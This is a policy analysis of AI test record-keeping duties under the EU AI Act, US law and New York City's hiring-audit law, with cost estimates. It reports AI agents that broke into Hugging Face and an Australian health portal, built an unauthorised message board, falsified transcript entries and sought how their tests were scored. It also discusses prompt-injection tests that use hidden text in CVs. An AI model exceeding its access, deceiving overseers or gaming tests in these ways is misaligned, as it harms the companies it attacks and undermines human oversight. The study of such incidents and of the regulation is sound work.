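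In such a case, test records can show what a company knew when it made a promise. If the CV company told American employers that hidden text couldn't affect its rankings, the 12 successes from June 2028 would be evidence of deception. Investigators can also ask for emails and drafts, which may reveal more than a technical file. If the company resists, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce its demand.

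California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over its agents' July break-in at Hugging Face. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026). Records of earlier tests are important evidence of whether the attack was foreseeable. They would help California if OpenAI's agents had tried something similar in a test, and OpenAI if the agents had gone through a series of demanding tests without doing so.

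In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. This can cover more than a request under the AI Act, which has to relate to compliance with the Act. However, general law doesn't require a developer to create good records. A company that never tested has no results to hand over, and the authority then has to prove that failing to test was unlawful. In the EU, the missing test report would already count against the CV company.

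### Keeping evidence once a case is likely

American law imposes a duty to preserve existing evidence. It begins when a company reasonably expects a lawsuit, which can be well before anyone files one. The company must then suspend routine deletion of relevant material, including chat messages that normally disappear after 90 days. A developer whose AI agents have broken into another company's systems would struggle to argue that it did not expect legal action.

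If a company loses electronic evidence because it failed to take reasonable steps to preserve it, and the evidence cannot be replaced, a federal court can order measures to make up for the harm to the other side. The harshest measures, such as telling the jury to presume that the lost evidence was unfavourable to the company, require a finding that the company intended to deprive the other side of it. State courts have their own rules. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime.

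The AI Act has a narrower rule for serious incidents, which include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Under Article 73, the provider must report such an incident and investigate it. It must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. If hidden text had led to unlawful discrimination, the CV company could not install a new filter and overwrite the old version without informing them first. The authority must then take appropriate measures within seven days of the report, according to Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER IX*.

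Another problem is that developers of general-purpose models could lawfully delete some of the evidence years before the Commission's time limit for fining them expires. The limit is normally five years, but each formal step, such as a request for documents, restarts the period, up to a total of ten years. Under the Code of Practice, descriptions of tests are to be kept for ten years, which roughly matches that maximum, but incident records for only five. Raw outputs have no stated period.

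### Confidentiality and the right to a defence

Authorities need the exact hostile texts, and the company has good reason to worry about sending them. Article 78 requires authorities to protect trade secrets and source code, request only strictly necessary data, secure what they receive and delete it when they no longer need it. The applicant who complained has no right under the Act to see the test record, which is frustrating for her but keeps the texts from other applicants.

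The company also needs to know the case against it. Before a national authority orders a measure, it must give the company at least ten working days to respond, unless the matter is urgent. The company can then point out, for example, that the inspector's 100 attempts all used the same unusual text.

The rules for model developers are more detailed. They have been in force since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). After the Commission sends its preliminary findings, the developer has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. The developer receives every document mentioned in the findings, with other parties' secrets removed. Normally, only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can see the full file, and they may not share it with the developer.

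This arrangement seems reasonable where the file contains a competitor's test results or an external evaluator's questions. It could still make a technical defence harder, because the engineers who know the model best can't see all the evidence. The company's outside experts can ask the Commission to release a version without the confidential parts.

### Can anyone read the records?

Supervision of high-risk systems depends on national authorities, which many countries have been slow to set up. By March 2026, only 8 of the 27 member states had told the Commission about their single contact point for market surveillance, which was due by 2 August 2025, according to a European Parliament briefing that Gao cites. This figure is only a rough measure of readiness, because a contact point isn't a team of inspectors. But a country that has missed this step is unlikely to have many people who can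 judge a prompt injection test.

Regulators can manage the volume of material from a system like the CV company's. The June 2028 test and retest produced 2,100 rankings, which a person could review in 35 hours at one minute each and a script could rescore in seconds. It is harder to know that the scoring rule needs checking. Able Laboratories passed several inspections in which inspectors looked only at the paper records.

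Records of long agent tests are much harder to inspect. Inspectors must be able to check an AI reviewer's work, and authorities will have to compete with AI developers to hire people with that expertise.

National authorities can ask the EU's scientific panel of independent experts for help, but the AI Office first evaluates whether the request is necessary and proportionate, according to SpringLex's *Article 14 Requests for support by market surveillance authorities* (2025). The AI Office can also appoint its own outside experts and auditors. When choosing experts to evaluate a model, it must consider any contracts they have had with developers over at least the previous 12 months. This protects independence but could rule out some of the most experienced testers.

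Money is another constraint. The amended Act requires "adequate resources" for the AI Office but does not specify staff numbers, and it leaves the amount of funding to the EU's budget procedure. The AI Office can recover the costs of supervising AI systems from companies that break the rules, but it must first fund the investigation that finds the breach.

Sharing the work among national regulators would help more. If the CV company sells the same version in ten countries, one regulator could carefully review the record of its June 2028 test for all ten. Article 74 lets authorities propose joint investigations, with support from the AI Office, when a category of high-risk systems presents a serious risk in at least two countries.

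## What evidence is there that record-keeping duties work?

Nobody can yet measure whether the EU's record-keeping duties for high-risk systems work, because they don't start until December 2027. The Commission has also had the power to enforce the duties for general-purpose models for only a few months. The evidence is therefore indirect, and comes from an investigation that relied on a developer's records, a New York City law on hiring software, and reviews of what AI developers publish about their tests. It suggests that records help investigators a great deal when they are nearly complete. The evidence on whether a legal duty leads companies to create such records is much weaker.

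### The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let three outside researchers study the agents' records at its offices. Two came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes six days of their work. OpenAI supplied the records in stages, so the researchers investigated the same event three times with different amounts of evidence.

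The main records were transcripts, each covering one agent's actions and written reasoning. The researchers also had a copy of a message board that the agents had set up without permission.

| Visit | Transcripts | Share of relevant activity they covered | What the researchers could conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, later about 285 | Unknown | Nothing with confidence |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 | Roughly 30%, by OpenAI's later estimate | How agents reasoned about ethics, but not how well they coordinated |
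| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | A little over 90% | The order of events, who organised what, and that agents had falsified some entries |

The researchers discovered the gap themselves. On the second visit, they picked 100 messages at random from the board and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. Fifteen messages concerned the attack, and the researchers could trace only three. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages, traced 25%, and then collected the larger set. On the third visit, the researchers took a new random sample of 100 messages and matched all but one to an agent in the set. They could therefore be 95% confident that at least about 95% of the board's messages had a match in the set.

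An inspector could check the CV company in much the same way. If the AI developer has a list of every request from the company's test account, the inspector can pick 100 at random and look for each one in the company's file. If the company had recorded only one of five equal batches, about 80 would be missing. The check works only for activity that left a record elsewhere, so METR's version couldn't reveal an agent that joined the attack without using the board.

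With the larger set, the researchers found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. Most of the agents seemed to be looking for information about how their test was scored more than for the answers. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained entries the agents had falsified. Those entries were small experiments, but an earlier search for deception had missed them. Having more records probably explains most of this progress, though by the third visit the researchers also had more time and faster access to AI tools.

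Some gaps remained in the evidence. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the researchers estimated them from moments when an agent saw a clock. In a check of this method, the median error was 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours. By the time OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, agents had gained enough control of the system to alter the board. The researchers thought it unlikely that they had, but couldn't rule it out. The researchers also couldn't rerun anything on the research prototype behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had switched it off.

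Nobody could read 1,300 very long transcripts in six days, so the researchers delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. The same model powered about 5% of the agents under investigation. It made mistakes, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the researchers couldn't rule out that it had misled them on purpose.

OpenAI also set the limits of the inquiry. It asked the researchers to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR gives an official start date of 26 June but says almost all the transcripts were from 7 July or later. The inquiry didn't cover earlier incidents in training, a later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, or the quality of OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the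 report. METR says that nothing important to its conclusions was lost, except where the report notes otherwise. It also admits that it didn't want to discourage companies from inviting researchers in, and that this affected some judgement calls.

A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, called the terms "extremely restrictive" and wanted the kind of access that US transport accident investigators have, by law if necessary. That criticism seems fair about scope. An authority with legal powers could have asked for the records from May and June, and wouldn't have needed OpenAI's goodwill for its next case.

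The investigation is strong evidence that detailed records are useful, but it doesn't show that a legal duty leads companies to keep them. The Code of Practice sets no retention period for raw outputs, so OpenAI probably had the transcripts because its own researchers use them. The investigators also finished their visits within six weeks of the break-in, so their work doesn't show how useful such records would be after five or ten years.

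### Holding records without disclosing them

OpenAI's own investigation, which went back further than METR's, found warning signs from weeks before the break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). During one training run, agents increasingly learned to probe their environment when their proper tools failed, and the training process sometimes rewarded them for it. OpenAI therefore had records before the break-in that could help explain it afterwards, but they did not lead OpenAI to prevent it.

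OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, validated key findings. But OpenAI chose the advisers and decided what to publish. Others may see more than OpenAI published, because Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed the company and California has sued it.

By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). This counts in favour of OpenAI's records, because a company can't describe an incident it has no trace of. But outsiders can't tell from the published cases whether there were others.

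In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government didn't hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

The delay could reflect either of two failures. If OpenAI noticed the breach in June, it had the information and didn't pass it on, and a duty to keep records would have changed nothing. If it noticed only when staff searched old logs in September, Australia found out because the logs existed, but somebody should have read them sooner. A deadline for notifying victims addresses the first failure but does little about the second if it runs from when the developer becomes aware of the incident, as it does under the EU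 Code.

METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 comes closer to a test of legal duties. Since July 2023, employers in the city that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion have had to get an independent audit of each tool every year, publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The audits measure racial and sex bias rather than resistance to attack, but the law covers the same kind of product as the CV-ranking system.

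In *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students acted as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023, for up to 30 minutes each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had published an audit.

The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human decisions. Employers judge for themselves whether they meet this test, so a missing report could mean that the employer uses no such tool, thinks its tool is exempt, or is breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider can count only the employers that comply. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up email, 23 said that the law didn't apply to them.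 One said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in the city.

The sample came mainly from employers that hire Cornell University graduates, and the law was only months old. The students also couldn't see notices that employers send after someone applies. The true compliance rate could therefore be higher than these figures.

The most revealing evidence on record-keeping comes from interviews with auditors in a companion study. Several said that clients had paid for an audit of a tool that the law covered and then declined to publish the results. Lawyers may well have advised this, since a poor result could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination, while the fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 a day per violation. In these cases the law seems to have got employers to test their tools but not to publish the results. A duty to keep the full audit and give it to a regulator on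 request might have preserved the evidence, although employers would still have worried about it reaching a court.

The published results fit this account. Auditors report an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.8. A ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published reports were below that level, yet auditors in the interviews said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below it.

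### What the published audits contained

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, looked at the quality of the documents. They collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, which came to 116 audits in 44 reports. Of these audits, 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This figure is higher than the earlier one but doesn't contradict it, because it counts audits, each of which contains many ratios.

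Many reports would have been of little use to an investigator. In 83% of the audits, data on race or sex was missing for some applicants, sometimes for more than half of them. Reports often lacked a version number for the tool, so Gerchick and colleagues couldn't tell whether a change between 2023 and 2024 came from the tool or from the data. They found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

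Some employers or auditors also overwrote old audits by posting new ones at the same web address. One report disappeared while the researchers were still checking their data, and they had to drop it because they hadn't saved a proper copy. They recommend that future laws require employers to file each audit with the enforcement agency and keep earlier ones available. These losses are the best evidence in the New York studies for a separate retention duty, because publication alone didn't preserve the record for even two years.

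### One problem or 17?

New York State's comptroller, its chief auditor, later examined how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed published audits from 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

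The 17 are only potential violations, and the city has declined to investigate them all fully. Even so, the comparison suggests that the ability to review records matters at least as much as the records themselves. Both groups had the same documents, so the city's staff presumably had a good enough record to find more than one problem but lacked the procedure and expertise to do it.

The 32 companies weren't a random sample either. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the department took them from lists of employers with published audits that researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled. The review therefore didn't cover employers that had published nothing. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI, which sells bias audits and stands to gain from stricter enforcement.

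Complaints didn't fill the gap. When the comptroller's staff tested the city's hotline, 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer. The EU's system for hiring software also depends heavily on complaints, so it could have the same problem.

The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had forced it to rely on complaints. It accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It refused to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint. Wright and colleagues had written that the law gives the department no power to do this, but the comptroller concluded that the department has this power but rarely uses it.

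### What AI developers publish about their tests

Reviews of published test results cover far more developers than the METR investigation, but they measure disclosure rather than record-keeping. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators. The average score fell to 40 points from 58 the year before.

Part of the fall comes from changes to the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) set stricter criteria for several indicators and added companies such as xAI and Midjourney, which scored 14 each. But some developers also stopped publishing information they had previously published. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy used to train its model, but in 2025 it did not. Companies can stop voluntary disclosure at any time, which is an argument for some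 kind of legal duty.

Developers tend to publish results from tests of their models' abilities and risks, but Wan and colleagues found that they often give too little detail for others to repeat those tests. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice scored slightly higher than other developers, but mostly because they published more about matters such as usage policies. Companies also chose whether to sign, so the difference may have existed before the Code did.

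*Evaluation Cards* (2026) examined 213 published results for OpenAI's GPT-5 and found that 202 left out at least one of two basic settings, the randomness of the model's output and the maximum length of its answers. On a set of mathematics problems called MATH-500, three organisations reported scores ranging from 84.7% to 98.9%, a gap that a reader can't explain without knowing how each ran the test. Organisations other than OpenAI produced 87% of the 213 results, so poor reporting is common across the field, including among the outside testers on whom a regulator might want to rely.

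Safety tests have similar problems. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), a position paper addressed to a leading AI conference, argues that developers usually publish scores, summaries or selected examples, but not enough for an independent researcher to rerun a test. Its main example is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and outside bodies published evaluations, but important sections of the risk assessment remained blacked out. The paper also credits Anthropic with using a fixed set of about 100,000 web documents for one test so that it could be repeated. For other kinds of test there may be nothing to rerun, because developers of leading models rarely report any results on responsible AI benchmarks, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*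 (2026).

These reviews don't show that developers keep poor records. OpenAI's score in the transparency index fell 14 points between 2024 and 2025, but in August 2026 it was able to give METR about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning. When a published score is missing its settings, the developer may have them on file or nobody may have saved them, and only someone with a right to see the files can find out. The reviews therefore support giving regulators access more clearly than they support longer retention.

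### Has paperwork displaced real testing?

Some of the New York City audits seem to have produced a record without testing the tool. If an employer has too little data from real applicants, the law allows the auditor to use test data, and 16% of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected did so. In some of these, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator. If an auditor draws every group's scores from the same range, about half of each large group will land above the median, so every impact ratio will be close to 1 and the tool will appear fair regardless of its effect on real people.

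The CV company could do the equivalent by filling its test log with invented rankings. The log would have a date, a signature and a result, so it could satisfy an inspector who checked only for those.

This is evidence of empty compliance, which is a little different from displacement. To show displacement, a study would have to find companies that used to test properly and then did less because the paperwork took up their time or gave them an easier way to comply. None of these studies measured how employers or developers tested before a duty began. The transparency index has a related weakness. Developers that prepared their own reports for it scored considerably higher, which could mean that more open companies write reports or that writing a report earns points. Under either explanation, the higher scores don't show how well those companies test their models.

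The start of the EU's duties for high-risk systems would be a good opportunity to study whether record-keeping duties work. Researchers could compare how many attacks providers tried in tests, how many faults they found and how many they repaired in the years before and after. Researchers would need test records from before the duties start, which most providers have no duty under the AI Act to keep.

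## What does mandatory record-keeping cost, and what harm could it do?

For a product like the CV-ranking system, keeping test records should cost far less than running the tests, and storing the files should cost almost nothing. The more serious objections are that companies may avoid looking for bad results or writing them down, and that attackers would have reason to steal a complete archive of successful attacks.

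### What the official estimate counts

Nobody has yet measured what the EU's duties for high-risk systems cost, and the most detailed estimate predates the Act. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) produced it for the European Commission in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*. They estimated how long an average company would spend on each planned duty for one AI product worth €170,000, priced staff time at €32 an hour, and added the cost of extra staff and outside services.

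| Yearly cost for one product | Staff time | Extra staff and services | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents and record-keeping | 37 hours (€1,190) | €3,200 | €4,390 |
| Accuracy, robustness and security, including tests | 79 hours (€2,533) | €8,200 | €10,733 |
| All five planned requirements | 343 hours (€10,977) | €18,300 | €29,277 |

Record-keeping makes up 15% of the total, and the row that includes testing makes up 37%, though that row also includes some of the work of recording test results. It covers only about 30 hours of outside red teaming, less than half of what the CV company bought in June 2028.

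Keeping the datasets themselves takes only 23 minutes of the 37 hours for record-keeping. Describing how the finished system works takes almost 15 hours, and protecting confidential information takes 13. The researchers assumed these times and checked them with companies. They did not include legal advice or the cost of a delayed launch.

### The €400,000 small business

The quality management system that Article 17 requires costs much more. Renda and colleagues estimate that a company with 100 employees would pay €193,000 to €330,050 to set up the system and get one product approved, plus €71,400 a year. Those figures include audits by a notified body, which a hiring system doesn't need. Without the audits, the range falls to about €125,000 to €225,000, plus €62,400 a year for one full-time employee.

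In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, used the same study to claim that the Act would cost the European economy more than €30 billion by 2025, and a small business up to €400,000 for one product. CEPS, the research institute that led the study, objected in *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021). The Center seems to have reached the €30 billion figure by applying the 17% cost of compliance (€29,277 out of €170,000) to all spending on AI, but the study assumed that only about 10% of systems would be high-risk and that many companies already did part of the work. With those assumptions, the study's projections for 2021 to 2025 add up to about €4.4 billion, including outside assessments.

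CEPS was defending its own work, but it is clearly right about the €30 billion. The €400,000 is harder to dismiss. It is the top of the set-up range plus one year's maintenance, so it is a worst case for the first year. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff left quality systems out of the official impact assessment because most companies that make AI already have one. Renda and colleagues thought smaller firms were less likely to have one, and a hiring start-up may well have to build one from scratch. But most of the €400,000 would pay for procedures and oversight, and only a little for test records.

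*EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) assumed that five people would need three months to make one general-purpose model comply with a draft of the rules. That work covered evaluations, documentation and a quality system. Fifteen months of staff time is a small expense for a developer that spends $100 million or more on training a model.

### Staff time against storage

The June 2028 test and retest produced 2,100 rankings. If each one takes 60 kilobytes, including the text of the ten CVs and the instructions to the model, and the original CV files add 70 megabytes, the record comes to about 0.2 gigabytes. The table below uses Renda and colleagues' hourly rates, but the working times and the storage price are assumptions.

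| Task | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | Two specialists, five 7.5-hour days each, at €200 an hour | €15,000 |
| Removing personal details from 200 honest CVs | 5 minutes each, at €32 an hour | €533 |
| Ordering the files, writing and signing the reports | 15 hours at €32 | €480 |
| Storing three copies for ten years | €0.02 per gigabyte per month | €1.44 |

Staff time costs far more than storage, and still would if wages or the storage price doubled. The files would have to be about 700 times larger for storage to cost as much as the people who prepare them.

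An agent test with a thousand runs of 5 gigabytes each would cost about €12,000 to store for ten years at the same price, or €1,200 if the tenfold compression that UK AISI reports also worked here. An AI developer can afford that for one test, but it may run many.

Some companies told the Commission that keeping vast amounts of data would be unworkable, because developers train a system over and over with different settings, data and software. This is a good argument against requiring developers to keep every intermediate version of a model and its training data, but a weak one against requiring them to keep test results, which are much smaller.

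### Would companies look less hard?

A company that records 12 successful attacks on its AI system creates evidence that could be used against it. It might therefore avoid looking for attacks, or discuss the results by phone to keep them out of writing.

There is fairly good evidence from cybersecurity that legal risk affects what people write down. After a data breach, a company usually hires specialists to find the cause, and anyone suing the company wants the specialists' report. In 2020 a US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over such a report to customers suing it over a breach. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) interviewed more than 60 lawyers, insurers, investigators and others. They found that lawyers often restricted what investigators could write or whom they could tell, and sometimes told them not to produce a report. The companies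 still investigated, so this is better evidence that legal risk reduces what people record than that it reduces how much they investigate.

European claimants have usually had less access to a company's internal documents, but the EU's new product liability rules will let courts order a company to disclose evidence. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The rules apply to products, including software, that reach the market after 9 December 2026. They cover injury, property damage and lost data, so they would rarely help a rejected job applicant. The maker of a medical AI system therefore has more reason to worry about what its test file contains than the maker of a hiring system.

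One reply is to punish companies that don't test. The AI Act partly does this, since a missing test report counts against the provider. But a company can comply by running only a few tests, because the Act doesn't specify how many hostile texts are enough. In the June 2028 test, six of the 40 hostile texts worked at least once. A tester who tried only five of the 40, chosen at random, would have had a 42% chance of missing all six, and the company could then have signed a truthful report of no successful attacks.

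Limited legal privilege addresses this more directly. American lenders have had it since the 1990s for tests of whether they discriminate, such as sending in pretend applicants of different races. If a lender tests voluntarily and corrects what it finds, regulators and applicants generally can't use the results against it in a credit discrimination case. Regulators and applicants can still learn that the lender ran a test and see the ordinary loan files.

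A similar rule for AI could protect the other 35 tests, which a cautious company would otherwise skip, while leaving the legally required tests open to inspection. But in the case of the applicant who complained in March 2029, the authority would lose the records that show what the company knew, unless the privilege applied only in private lawsuits.

Aviation has gone furthest in protecting people who report. Danish air traffic controllers filed about 15 incident reports a year when reporting could get them punished. In 2001 Denmark made reporting compulsory, with fines for failing to report, and promised not to punish controllers who reported on time, except for serious misconduct such as gross negligence. In the first year they filed 980 reports. The reform changed several things at once, so the increase can't all be attributed to the protection, and more reports don't necessarily mean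 safer flights. But the increase does suggest that compulsory reporting need not make people hide incidents if they can report them without being punished.

The Danish rules protect individuals, who don't profit from hiding a fault the way a company can. Under a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) programme for companies, an airline that promptly discloses an accidental violation and fixes it can usually avoid a fine. This kind of leniency works only if somebody checks the repair. In 2007 Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had missed compulsory checks for cracks on 46 planes, and an FAA supervisor let it keep flying them. The FAA later sought a $10.2 million fine.

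The objection is therefore right that unprotected records will contain less. Nobody seems to have shown that record-keeping duties make AI developers test less. Dropping the duty also wouldn't remove the incentive to write less down, because that incentive comes from any legal use of test results, including in ordinary lawsuits.

### An archive worth stealing

In 2015 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, disclosed that an attacker had read about 185 confidential bug reports, 53 of them about severe weaknesses. Mozilla had already fixed 43 of the 53 when the attacker saw them. It believed the attacker had used at least one of the other ten against Firefox users.

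These numbers show that theft of such records is a real danger, but also that most of the danger comes from weaknesses that nobody has repaired yet. A company has to keep records of those whatever the law requires, because its engineers need them to make the repairs. For ordinary software, a ten-year duty mainly adds old records of repaired faults.

This reply is weaker for language models. Engineers can rarely remove a weakness from a model as cleanly as they can fix a line of code, and an old attack may work on a new model or a competitor's. Some test outputs also stay dangerous whatever happens to the model. If a model tested in 2026 explained how to make a pathogen more infectious, the explanation would be just as useful to a terrorist in 2036.

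There are several ways to reduce the risk without giving up the record:

- **Tiered access.** Showing the exact wording only to a few named inspectors limits how many people can leak it, but the company still has to protect the original.
- **On-site inspection.** METR's researchers studied OpenAI's transcripts at its offices, which shows that outsiders can do serious work without taking copies away. But inspectors who leave everything with the company depend on it to preserve the evidence, so they need at least a fingerprint of the files held elsewhere.
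- **Separate retention periods.** A developer could keep its plans, scores and methods for ten years but destroy the most hazardous outputs after two, once an outside expert has rescored them. Nobody could then rescore them a third time.

The objection is weak for the CV company. A thief who stole its 64 hostile texts would learn some ways to cheat at job applications, and similar tricks already circulate on forums. Encrypting the file and restricting access should be enough. A law that required many complete copies could do real harm if the developer tests its models on biological weapons or cyberattacks, so the objection is strong in that case. Even then, the tests produce the dangerous material before any duty to keep it applies, so the practical issue is how long it is kept and who holds it.

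### Real applicants in a ten-year file

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets a company keep personal data only for as long as it needs the data for a stated purpose. People can ask the company to erase their data, unless the law requires it to keep the data. The AI Act's ten-year rule might therefore seem to override a rejected applicant's request for erasure.

The AI Act probably doesn't require companies to keep whole CVs used in testing. Annex IV doesn't clearly require the test data itself, so a company that kept 200 real CVs until 2038 would struggle to show that the Act obliged it to. The GDPR also still applies.

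The attack test avoids the problem because the testers made up the ten applicants, but the 200 honest CVs may belong to real people. Deleting only the names may not be enough, because an unusual career can identify someone. The company could instead replace the names, employers and dates, keep the layout, and check that the system treats the altered copies like the originals. For the CVs that lost text in pale grey type, it could invent new ones with the same fault.

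When testers reproduce an attack from the operational log, they should use an invented CV so that no real applicant's details end up in the ten-year file. The company may still need to keep the real log entry for a while if a complaint is likely, and the GDPR allows this where the company needs the data for legal claims.

Tests for discrimination create a sharper conflict, because they may need data on applicants' ethnicity, health or religion. The AI Act allows companies to use such data to find and correct bias if this is strictly necessary. Recital 9 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains why the amendments extended this permission to deployers and to AI systems that aren't high-risk. The company must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. It can keep the selection rate for each group and the script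 that calculated it, but an equality body that opens the file five years later can't check whether the testers assigned people to the right groups. Protecting the privacy of the people in the data seems worth that loss.

Trade secrets raise fewer problems, because keeping a file doesn't disclose it to anyone and authorities that request it have confidentiality duties. Companies had warned during the Commission's consultation that records could reveal code and undermine intellectual property. A stronger objection from the same consultation is that a company may have no right to keep licensed data for ten years. If it licensed a set of CVs for only six months, the file will have to describe a dataset that the company no longer holds.

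### Should smaller firms file less?

Industry groups say the burden falls hardest on small companies. The German AI Association (2026) wrote that the framework had "imposed disproportionate burdens" on start-ups and smaller firms. EAIF (2025), another AI industry group, warned of duplicate documentation for products such as cars and medical devices, which have their own safety rules. It also argued that start-ups would need at least 12 months to apply the technical standards once they existed, and asked for a delay of 12 to 24 months. Hiring systems received a 16-month delay.

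Renda and colleagues estimated that a company with 50 employees and no quality system would spend €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year, or roughly €4,300 to €6,400 per employee. A company with 100 employees would spend €2,600 to €4,000 per employee. This difference is an informed guess, because it follows from their assumption that half of the set-up costs and all of the yearly costs are the same for every company. Some of the people they interviewed said they might avoid making regulated AI products.

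According to the second recital of the amending regulation, the burden was heavier than expected because standards were late and national authorities were slow to prepare. A company that doesn't know what counts as a good enough test has to pay for legal advice that is still uncertain, and a shorter form does little to reduce that cost.

The expected savings from simpler documentation are also smaller than some headlines suggested. Eunews (2025) reported that the Commission's proposals, which included simpler technical documentation, would save at least €225 million a year. About €222.75 million of that would have come from dropping a duty to train staff about AI, but the final law only softened that duty. Giving small mid-caps the simpler documentation accounted for €2.5 million, or €2,000 for each of an estimated 1,250 companies. Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk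 systems, calls the changes more cosmetic than real in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026).

EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, called the Commission's package a major rollback of digital protections. Its criticism covered far more than test records, but it applies to the simplified form for smaller firms if that form lets a company replace its logs with a paragraph. An applicant who loses a job because of hidden text is harmed equally whether the seller has 60 employees or 6,000, and a small seller can have very large customers.

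There is a good argument that long forms don't produce honest evidence either. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) describes "avoision", behaviour between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion, in which a company meets the letter of a rule but defeats its purpose. It argues that high costs and heavy fines together push AI companies towards avoision. For the costs, it repeats the €400,000 and 17% figures that CEPS disputed. The €35 million fine it cites is for banned uses of AI, not for poor records. Still, New York City's bias audits with randomly generated scores show that avoision happens.

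On the evidence, the industry groups are right about quality systems and unclear rules, and their critics are right about logs. Most of the cost of documentation is the time people spend describing the system, explaining their choices and making the text readable for a regulator. A small firm could write much less of this, and an inspector could ask for the rest. The logs and original test reports already exist once the test is over, so leaving them out of the file would save very little money. It would also leave an inspector who doubted the short version with nothing to check it against.
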